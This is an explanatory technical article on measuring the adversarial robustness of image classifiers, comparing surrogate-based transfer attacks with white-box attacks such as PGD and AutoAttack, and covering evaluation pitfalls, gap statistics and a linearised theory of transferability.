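# Do surrogate-based black-box attacks measure the same robustness as white-box attacks on the same model?

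## What the two kinds of attack measure

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers usually estimate it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed. The most direct attacks use the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. When researchers don't have the weights, they often build the attack on a substitute model they control, then test whether the altered inputs also fool the real one. Researchers report both results as a percentage called robustness, but the two percentages can be far apart for the same model.

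### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ (an image's pixel values), computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes, and outputs the class $f(x)$ with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. For example, the model might label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person.

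An attack must have a limit on how much it can change a picture, since anyone can cause an error by swapping the picture for a different one. This limit is called the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Image studies mostly measure a change $\delta$ by its $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by at most 8. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Other fields need other limits. For example, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that altered malware must still work as malware.

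A white-box attack uses the weights of the target, the model whose robustness is in question. With the weights in hand, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss: for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the model's answer worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the workhorse of the field, takes a small step in that direction, clips the result back into the budget, and repeats:

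$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_\theta(x_t, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $L_\theta$ the loss of the model with weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ the clipping.

A transfer attack runs the same sort of procedure on a surrogate, a substitute model to which the attacker has full access, and then submits the result to the target. This can work because models that learn the same task often share weaknesses. In the strict version, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) calls the "transfer-only threat model", the attacker gets no feedback from the target and does not adapt the attack to it. A query-based attack needs no surrogate. It submits many trial inputs to the target and uses the outputs, which may be full scores or only a label, to estimate the gradient or steer a random search.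 Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks that don't use the target's weights, describes two main ways to do this: the surrogate supplies a good starting point or a narrower search space for the queries, or the attacker uses the target's outputs to retrain or reweight the surrogates.

Surrogates differ in how their makers trained them, and the most important difference comes from adversarial training, the leading defence. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each image, as in this formula, which Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, take from Madry and colleagues:

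$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In practice, each training step runs a short PGD attack to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to move toward the outer minimum. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), an undefended model classified 96.3% of them correctly, while the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture classified 85.3% correctly.

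A standard surrogate is trained in the ordinary way, and a robust surrogate is trained to resist attack. The choice between them affects the robustness estimate. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models and found that attackers do better on average when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. They also found that benchmarks using only undefended surrogates can understate the damage to accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Awad and colleagues, using a much larger budget of 16/255, found that robust surrogates were stronger against both defended and undefended targets, so the advantage of matching surrogate to target may not hold everywhere.

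### Why every attack gives an upper bound

The quantity that all these attacks are meant to estimate is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

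where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is in the words "for all". A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so the number of allowed versions of a single picture runs to nearly 3,800 digits. Cleverer methods than enumeration do not remove the problem: Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

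So evaluators run an attack $A$, which picks one allowed version $A(x_i)$ of each input, and report the accuracy on those:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)$$

The inequality holds for each input separately. If the model is right on every allowed version of an input, it is right on the version the attack picked. The converse fails because the model may be right on that version and wrong on another that the attack didn't reach. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the input is robust, although a successful one proves that it is vulnerable. As a result, weaker attacks give a higher reported accuracy and make the model look safer.

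One entry in RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, shows how large the error can get. The model's developers had claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks used for the ranking, reduced the same model's robust accuracy to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran one of the four, a query-based attack, from 30 random starting points instead of one, which reduced it to 7.40%.

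Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for particular inputs, that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. This bound is often far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind. Another option is to test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a modified copy of the defence that is vulnerable by construction and running the original attack on it. If the attack fails on this copy too, its failure on the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

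Transfer attacks are subject to the same inequality, but they can fail in an additional way. Either kind of attack can miss a vulnerable input because its search is too weak. A transfer attack can also miss one because it finds an adversarial example for the surrogate that the target classifies correctly. In principle, an attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, including using a surrogate. Carlini and colleagues therefore call white-box attacks a "strict super-set" of black-box ones and expect them to do better. That ordering applies to the best possible attack of each kind. In actual runs, the black-box attack sometimes does better, notably under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

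### Worst case or realistic outsider

People often use a surrogate because the company that runs the model keeps its weights secret. Some evaluators have the weights but still use a surrogate, to predict what a realistic outsider could achieve. Fenaux and colleagues reason that owners guard their weights closely and can limit the number of queries, whereas a transfer attack requires only one contact with the target, when the attacker submits the finished input. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants to get past a victim's scanner but can't query it beforehand.

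That is a different question from the one robust accuracy answers. Robustness against an outsider is the accuracy that remains under the best attack from some limited set $\mathcal{A}$, the set of attacks the outsider is able to mount:

$$\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

This number can never be lower than robust accuracy, and it may be much higher even if no one has made a mistake. Worst-case robustness matters even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but a deliberate search for failures might reveal it. When the aim is to learn whether a system can fail, it doesn't matter whether an outsider could find the failure.

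Surrogate-based and white-box attacks can give very different results on the same model, as they do on PubDef, a defence that Sitawarin and colleagues trained specifically to withstand attacks from publicly available models. They assumed an attacker who has full access to all such models but cannot train one or send repeated queries. They tested 264 transfer attacks, combining 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 88.6% accuracy against the strongest of these, while the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture kept 68.8% under the same test. A query-based attack with 1,000 queries per image cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8% but the adversarially trained model's only to 67.3%. A PGD attack with access to PubDef's weights and enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%.

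The 88.6% is a sound answer to the question Sitawarin and colleagues asked, but it is far too high as an estimate of worst-case accuracy. It also depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{A}$, and researchers disagree about what that choice should be. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) accept that a defender may keep weights secret, but hold that a compelling threat model (the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do) should at least grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Under those terms, the 8.8% is the more relevant figure. Sitawarin and colleagues reply that defending against such strong attackers has sacrificed too much ordinary accuracy for too little protection, and that system-level measures can deal with queries. One existing measure of this type, adding random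 noise to the inputs, raised PubDef's accuracy under the 1,000-query attack to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images to 88.9%.

They also concede that attackers can extract the weights of a model that ships on users' devices, and that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate. An estimate of robustness to outsiders therefore holds only while the weights stay secret and outsiders have no better surrogates than those in the test. The estimate is also an upper bound on that robustness, because other surrogates might produce more successful attacks. A tester who sees few successes with one poorly chosen surrogate learns little about an outsider who will try twenty.

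### Agreement on the level, the ranking and the inputs

A surrogate-based estimate of robustness can "agree" with a white-box one in several senses, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a target model classifies 1,000 test inputs correctly. Within the same budget, a white-box attack breaks 400 of them and a transfer attack breaks 60, of which 55 are among the 400.

Level agreement means that both methods give the same robustness figure. Here, robust accuracy is 60% under the white-box attack and 94% under the transfer attack, a gap of 34 percentage points. The transfer attack succeeds 15% as often as the white-box attack (60 inputs against 400). These figures depend on which inputs one counts. If the test set also included 250 images that the model misclassified before any attack, robust accuracy over all 1,250 would be 48% and 75.2%, while the attack success rates on the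 original thousand would remain 40% and 6%. Studies differ on which inputs they count. For example, *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines success as any change in the model's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

Per-input agreement is the extent to which the two attacks break the same inputs. Of the 60 inputs that the transfer attack breaks, the white-box attack also breaks 55 (92%), compared with about 24 expected if the attacks were independent. The transfer attack's successes are therefore good evidence that an input is also vulnerable to the white-box attack. Its failures are much less informative, since the white-box attack breaks 345 of the 940 inputs that survive the transfer attack, more than a third. The five inputs that only the transfer attack breaks are also real failures, so at least 405 inputs are vulnerable and robust accuracy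 is at most 59.5%. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) recommends this way of counting, which keeps whichever attack worked on each input, and calls it attack bundling. The combined bound is always at least as tight as that of the best single attack.

Testing whether the two attacks rank models in the same order requires a second model. Suppose the white-box attack breaks 300 of 1,000 inputs on this model and the transfer attack breaks 90. The second model is then more robust than the first by the white-box figures, at 70% against 60%, but less robust by the transfer figures, at 91% against 94%. Anyone who relied on the transfer figures would choose the wrong model. If the transfer attack had broken only 45 inputs on the second model, the order would have been right, but both transfer figures would still have been far too high. This kind of reversal occurs with PubDef and its adversarially trained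 rival. PubDef scores almost 20 points higher under transfer attacks, but the white-box attack reduces its accuracy to zero.

Even when two attacks give the same robust accuracy, they may break different inputs. Each could break 400 of the 1,000 inputs with only 160 in common, the overlap expected by chance. Both would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they would break 640 inputs, so the true robust accuracy would be at most 36%.

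## How a white-box attack is used as the reference

To measure the error in a surrogate-based estimate, researchers need a target model whose weights they have. They run the transfer attack without using those weights, then use them to attack the model directly on the same images.

### The procedure

1. Choose a target with available weights. Fix the test images, the perturbation budget and the rule for what counts as a success.
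2. Set the weights aside and treat the target as a closed system.
3. Choose the surrogates, either by downloading public models or by training new ones on data that the imagined outsider could get.
4. Build an altered version of each test image on the surrogates. Settle every choice, such as the number of steps, without consulting the target.
5. Submit the altered images to the target once, and record for each image whether the target gets it wrong.
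6. Attack the target directly, using its weights, and record the result for each image again.
7. Compare the two lists.

Information about the target most easily leaks in at step 4. When Suya and colleagues ran a transfer attack against an adversarially trained classifier, its success on the target peaked after about ten iterations, but the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end of the run. An outsider would not know when to stop. An evaluator who checks the target after every iteration and reports the best result has measured a stronger attacker than the one in the threat model.

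### What both attacks must share

The white-box and black-box attacks need the same images, budget, norm, success criterion, denominator and preprocessing, and comparable computing effort. Otherwise the difference between their results may come from these differences in setup rather than from access to the weights.

Comparing attacks at different budgets can distort the gap between them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports results for several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. The black-box attack, SPSA, is query-based and uses no surrogate, but the arithmetic would be the same for a transfer attack. On one adversarially trained model, SPSA left 39.0% accuracy at 8/255 and PGD, the white-box attack, left 29.5%, a gap of 9.5 points. At 16/255, they left 25.0% and 8.0%. Comparing SPSA at 8/255 with PGD at 16/255 would give a gap of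 31 points, and the opposite mismatch would make SPSA look 4.5 points stronger than PGD.

A mismatch in the norm has a similar effect. RobustBench has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line length of the change, with a budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attack that moves all 3,072 colour values by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, well over the $\ell_2$ budget.

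The success criterion matters because a targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, is much harder than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label. A targeted transfer attack will therefore look weak beside an untargeted white-box attack even if the surrogate is excellent.

Attacks should be compared on the same images, but Gomes may not have done this. Gomes's SPSA figures are all whole percentages, while the other attacks' figures include half percentages, which suggests 100 images for SPSA and 200 for the rest. If so, some of the difference between the attacks could come from the choice of images.

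Preprocessing is harder to match. ImageNet models differ in how they crop and resize images, and Croce and colleagues concede that this makes the attacker's search space "not fully comparable" across models. RobustBench treats preprocessing as a design choice and applies the same budget to every model. If a transfer attack produces images at the surrogate's resolution, resizing them for the target can also smooth away part of the alteration. A white-box attack that works directly on the target's resized input avoids this loss.

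### AutoAttack

The usual direct attack is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it because evaluators often choose a poor step size or loss for PGD and then overestimate robustness. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints it halves them and goes back to the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
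- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that pushes the image into each of nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** is a query-based random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Each white-box run gets 100 steps. The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it.

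The second loss is there because cross-entropy can go flat. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing a single prediction. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) cancels the constant:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

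Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD-CE left 89.48% accuracy and targeted APGD-DLR left 0%. Both are white-box attacks with the same budget. A transfer attack that made the model misclassify half the images would look very strong compared with APGD-CE but mediocre compared with targeted APGD-DLR.

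Combining attacks also helps when their scores are similar. On another defence, robust accuracy was 29.73% under targeted APGD-DLR and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under all four attacks together, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

AutoAttack became popular because it worked on other people's models without tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from published papers and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The results also vary little with the random seed, with a standard deviation below 0.02 points when Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four seeds on each of four models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic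 convergence checks and variety of attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, which relies on AutoAttack, as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

AutoAttack is only partly a white-box reference, because one of its four attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use the model's weights. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Square Attack was the strongest of the four or tied for strongest on all nine models. A study of how much access to the weights strengthens an attack should therefore report each attack's result as well as the combined one.

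### How much effort the reference gets

A reference attack that uses less computation makes the target look more robust. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) dropped FAB because he judged it much less effective than the other attacks on the models he was testing. To save computing power, he also cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. His accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Wang attributes the difference to some borderline images that survive the shorter search.

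Chance may also have contributed, because an accuracy of around 74% measured on 2,500 images has a standard error of 0.9 points. But the reduced settings could plausibly have added half a point to the measured accuracy. Croce and colleagues ran a reduced attack on the whole test set, with 20 steps against each of three target classes, and came within 0.5 points of the full evaluation on average. Wang re-ran all his baselines with the reduced settings, so his comparisons between models are fair. If he had copied the baselines from the leaderboard, the extra half point would have been larger than his smallest reported improvement of 0.4 points.

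Suya and colleagues argue that transfer attacks should be compared over equal time, rather than over equal numbers of steps as researchers usually do. An attacker wants the most successes in the available time, and a step of one attack can take far longer than a step of another. They compared transfer attacks that add different refinements to the same basic gradient method, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM with equal steps but worse with equal time, because MIDI-FGSM could take about twice as many steps in the same period.

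The usual step counts were also too low. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, and it still finished sooner than 40 steps of a slower attack. Stopping once the surrogates were fooled would have lost most of this gain, because success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately while success on the target kept rising. Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off, and comparing attacks at equal running time when resources are limited, though they acknowledge that running times are hard to standardise across hardware.

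Their experiments compare transfer attacks with one another. When comparing a transfer attack with a white-box attack, how long each should run depends on the purpose. To measure the error in a surrogate-based robustness estimate, both attacks should run until more computation stops helping. Otherwise, comparing a ten-step transfer attack with a 100-step white-box reference mixes the effect of the surrogate with the effect of stopping early. For comparing two attackers with the same resources, equal time makes sense, but someone has to decide whether to include the time spent training the surrogates. Downloaded models add no training time, while training a surrogate from scratch can take many times longer than the attack.

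### Attacks adapted to the defence

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test" for new defences and did not mean it to settle every case. RobustBench accepts only models that generally have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and don't run an optimisation loop when they classify an image. It also flags an entry when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the white-box attacks do, because this may mean the gradients are misleading.

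Outside these limits, and for flagged models, the reference should be an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker can revise the attack.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what its developers had claimed, using only known techniques. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are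 kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is little help to an attacker. The overestimated RobustBench entry in the previous section uses this defence.

If one part of a defence has no usable gradient, a white-box attacker can run the real defence forwards but substitute a smooth approximation of that part when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Some attacks need a better loss function, because even a perfect search for high loss fails when high loss doesn't correspond to a wrong answer.

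Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. Croce and Hein, by contrast, argue that the field needs an automatic test that doesn't depend on researchers' judgement, because researchers who try to follow the guidelines by hand still make mistakes. RobustBench combines the two approaches, with an automatic test for models that fit its restrictions and a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found by other means. A target that fits those restrictions is safer for a surrogate study, because a transfer attack and an unadapted white-box attack may both fail against an unusual defence and so give the same high accuracy.

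### The surrogate's successes belong in the reference

An attacker with the weights could also run the transfer attack, so an estimate of worst-case robustness has to count that attack's successes. The evaluator can include them by using attack bundling, described in the previous section. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends this method.

Adding surrogates can also let an attack with more access succeed with far fewer queries. Suya and colleagues first tried adversarial examples from four surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images where those examples had failed. Both this combination and Square Attack alone succeeded on every image, but the combination needed 117 queries on average, while Square Attack alone needed 2,317.

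Wang used surrogates in the reference attack. His defence combines an ordinary classifying layer with a second one that makes sudden jumps, so standard gradient attacks do poorly on it. He built two smoother surrogates from the defended model's own parts, attacked them, tested the results on the real model, and then ran Square Attack. Building the surrogates requires the model's weights, so the attack is white-box even though it never follows the gradient of the complete defence. Wang defines his final score as the minimum accuracy across the attacks, which, taken literally, is a looser bound than counting every image that any of them broke.

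Suppose that $a$ images out of $n$ fall to both the transfer attack and the direct attack, $b$ only to the direct attack and $c$ only to the transfer attack. The plain gap between the two success rates is $(b-c)/n$. Once the transfer attack's successes join the reference, the gap becomes

$$\frac{a+b+c}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b}{n}$$

which is the share of images that the transfer attack missed and the direct attack broke. The 1,000-image example from the previous section had $a=55$, $b=345$ and $c=5$, so the gap grows from 34.0 to 34.5 points.

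The evaluator should still report $c$ separately. A large $c$ means that the direct attack missed many vulnerable images, perhaps because of gradient masking. The evaluator also needs the original, separate lists to measure per-input agreement, because the combined reference list includes every success of the transfer attack and the match would look perfect however poor the surrogate was.

### Measures of the gap

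The simplest measures are the difference between the two success rates and their ratio, which is $(a+c)/(a+b)$ before pooling. The difference and the ratio can give different impressions, as in three of Gomes's models. The table again uses SPSA at 8/255 as the black-box attack, and uses the drop from unattacked accuracy as the share of images broken.

| Defence | Unattacked accuracy | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference (points) | Ratio of success rates |
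|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues' model | 88.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 0.68 |
| CURE | 77.5% | 48.0% | 33.5% | 14.5 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 34.0 | 0.35 |

SPSA finds about two-thirds as many failures as AutoAttack on each of the first two models, but the error in the robustness figure is much larger for CURE because CURE has more failures to find. The difference between the two attacks' results is the better measure of how wrong a reported accuracy is, while the ratio is more informative about the attack.

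Researchers usually compare rankings of models with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the 11 published defences that Gomes tested, the correlation between accuracy under SPSA and under AutoAttack is 0.29. It rises to 0.71 without Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, the two defences in which Gomes saw signs of gradient masking. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which models are included. Adding undefended models can raise it, because they will rank at the bottom under nearly any attack.

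A common measure of overlap between the failing inputs is $a/(a+b+c)$, the number that both attacks break divided by the number that either breaks. In the 1,000-image example it is 55/405, or 14%. The highest possible value there is 15%, because the transfer attack breaks only 60 images and the direct attack breaks 400, so the low figure doesn't show that the attacks disagree strongly. The share of the transfer attack's successes that the direct attack also breaks, 92% here, better separates how many images each attack breaks from whether they break the same ones.

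Another approach measures how much extra distortion the weaker attack needs to succeed as often as the stronger one. On the adversarially trained model from the budget example, PGD left 29.5% accuracy at 8/255. By linear interpolation between its two results, SPSA would reach the same accuracy at about 13.4/255, or 1.7 times the budget. This measure remains informative when the white-box attack succeeds on every image at the standard budget, as it does on most undefended models. It requires runs at several budgets. For a transfer attack, the evaluator should record the smallest budget that worked on each image, because a larger change built on the surrogate may fail where a smaller one succeeded.

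### Uncertainty in a paired comparison

Both attacks run on the same images, so their results are paired, and the uncertainty of the difference comes mainly from the images on which they disagree. With $d=(b-c)/n$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose that a direct attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack breaks 385, with 380 in common. The direct attack alone breaks $b=20$ images and the transfer attack alone breaks $c=5$, so the gap is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.5. If the evaluator had kept only the two totals and treated them as independent samples, the interval would run from about −2.8 to 5.8, and the gap would look like noise. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such paired data, gives a p-value of about 0.4%, which is the probability that 25 fair coin tosses would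 split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5. The test is not meaningful after pooling, because pooling forces $c$ to zero.

For the ratio, the overlap or the extra distortion, a bootstrap is easier. The evaluator draws $n$ images at random from the test set with replacement, keeping each image's two results paired, then recalculates the measure. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the measure varies. For a rank correlation, the evaluator has to resample the models too, and with only 11 of them the interval will be wide.

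None of these intervals accounts for the choice of surrogate. An interval based on 10,000 images can be very narrow and still apply to only one surrogate. To measure how much the estimate depends on that choice, the evaluator has to repeat the transfer attack with other surrogates, including retrained copies of the original.

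## Theory: when a surrogate attack should match a direct one

How far a transfer attack falls short of a white-box attack depends mainly on how well the surrogate's gradient substitutes for the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derives a formula for this shortfall that holds for small changes to the input. It predicts how far apart the two robustness figures should be and when they should rank models differently.

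### How much each attack raises the loss

Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at an input $x$, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. If an attack adds a small change $\delta$, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\;\approx\;\delta^\top g=\sum_j \delta_j g_j$$

which is each pixel's change times the slope of the loss for that pixel, added up. This step, called linearisation, treats the loss as a flat slope and ignores its curvature.

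The transfer attacker can't see $g$, so he picks the $\delta$ that raises the surrogate's loss most. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, that change points along $\hat g$ and has the full length $\varepsilon$, so $\delta=\varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. Inserting it into the target's loss gives

$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\,R,\qquad R=\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2\,\|g\|_2}$$

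$R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when following the surrogate would lower the target's loss. The white-box attacker uses $g$ itself, for which $R=1$:

$$\Delta_{\text{white}}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction $R$ of the white-box gain. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. With an alignment of 0.3, the attack loses 70% of the gain but still does far better than a random direction, which typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given gradient in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

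Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best change moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, and the surrogate only determines whether each one goes up or down: $\delta_j=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_j)$. Where the surrogate's sign matches the target's, the target's loss rises by $\varepsilon|g_j|$. Where it doesn't, the loss falls by the same amount. If the matching pixels carry a share $m$ of the target's total gradient weight $\|g\|_1=\sum_j|g_j|$, then

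$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1\,\big(m-(1-m)\big)=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1\,(2m-1),\qquad \Delta_{\text{white}}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

A surrogate with the right sign on 60% of the weight thus yields only 20% of the white-box gain, and one with the right sign on 50% yields none. A surrogate needs the right sign on 95% of the weight to reach 90% of the gain.

An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the features. The best linear attack puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest gradient, so a surrogate attack's success depends on whether the target is also sensitive to the surrogate's top feature. The cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, taken over all features, can be a poor predictor of this.

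### From loss to robust accuracy

An input changes label once the loss has risen by a certain amount, called the input's margin. Suppose the budget is $\varepsilon=0.5$, the target's gradient has length 4 at every input, and the alignment is 0.3. The white-box attack raises the loss by $0.5\times4=2.0$ and the transfer attack raises it by $2.0\times0.3=0.6$. If the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the white-box attack breaks 50% of the inputs and the transfer attack breaks 15%. The reported robust accuracies are therefore 50% and 85%.

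The success rates have the same ratio as the gains only because the margins are spread evenly. If every margin were between 1 and 2, the white-box attack would break every input and the transfer attack would break none. If every margin were below 0.6, both attacks would break every input, even with a poor surrogate. Matching success rates at a large budget are therefore weak evidence that the surrogate is good.

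Since the formula multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $R$, a transfer attack with alignment 0.3 has the same effect as a white-box attack with 30% of the budget. To match the white-box attack at full budget, it would need a budget $1/R \approx 3.3$ times as large, which is about 1.67 in this example. This ratio is the extra distortion proposed in the previous section as a measure of the gap.

Because $R$ can't exceed 1, the formula also implies that the white-box attack should break every input that the transfer attack breaks. If only the transfer attack breaks an input, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as curvature or a failed search. Demontis and colleagues did find that surrogates beat the direct attack in some of their tests of poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

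### How the ranking can reverse

This example has two targets and one surrogate, again with $\varepsilon=0.5$. Target A has a gradient of length 4 and an alignment of 0.1 with the surrogate. Target B has a gradient of length 2 and an alignment of 0.5.

| | White-box gain | Transfer gain | Robust accuracy, white-box | Robust accuracy, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 50% | 95% |
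| Target B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |

The accuracies assume the same even spread of margins from 0 to 4. A is 25 points less robust than B under the white-box attack, but looks 7.5 points more robust under the transfer attack.

With equal margins, the transfer attack ranks A and B correctly as long as $\|g_A\|R_A>\|g_B\|R_B$. A's gradient is twice as long as B's, so the ranking is correct as long as B's alignment is less than twice A's. Here it is five times A's, so the attack reverses the order. A surrogate can therefore be poorly aligned with every target and still rank them correctly, if its alignment is about the same for all of them.

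Even with equal alignment, a transfer attack can rank models differently from a white-box attack when the models' margins differ. A transfer attack with alignment 0.3 ranks models as a white-box attack with 30% of the budget would. If one model has a few extremely fragile inputs and another has many moderately fragile ones, the first looks less robust at the small budget but more robust at the full one.

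### What agreement requires

For the two attacks to give the same robustness figure, the argument needs all of the following:

- The target's loss is close to a straight slope everywhere within the budget.
- The gradient alignment is close to 1 at nearly every input, or the budget is so large that even the smaller gain is enough.
- The transfer attack uses its full budget. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate may not carry far enough to fool the target.
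- The target's gradient is informative, so that the white-box attack achieves the gain in the formula.
- The limits on pixel values don't interfere. The derivation allows any change within the budget, but a white pixel can't get brighter.

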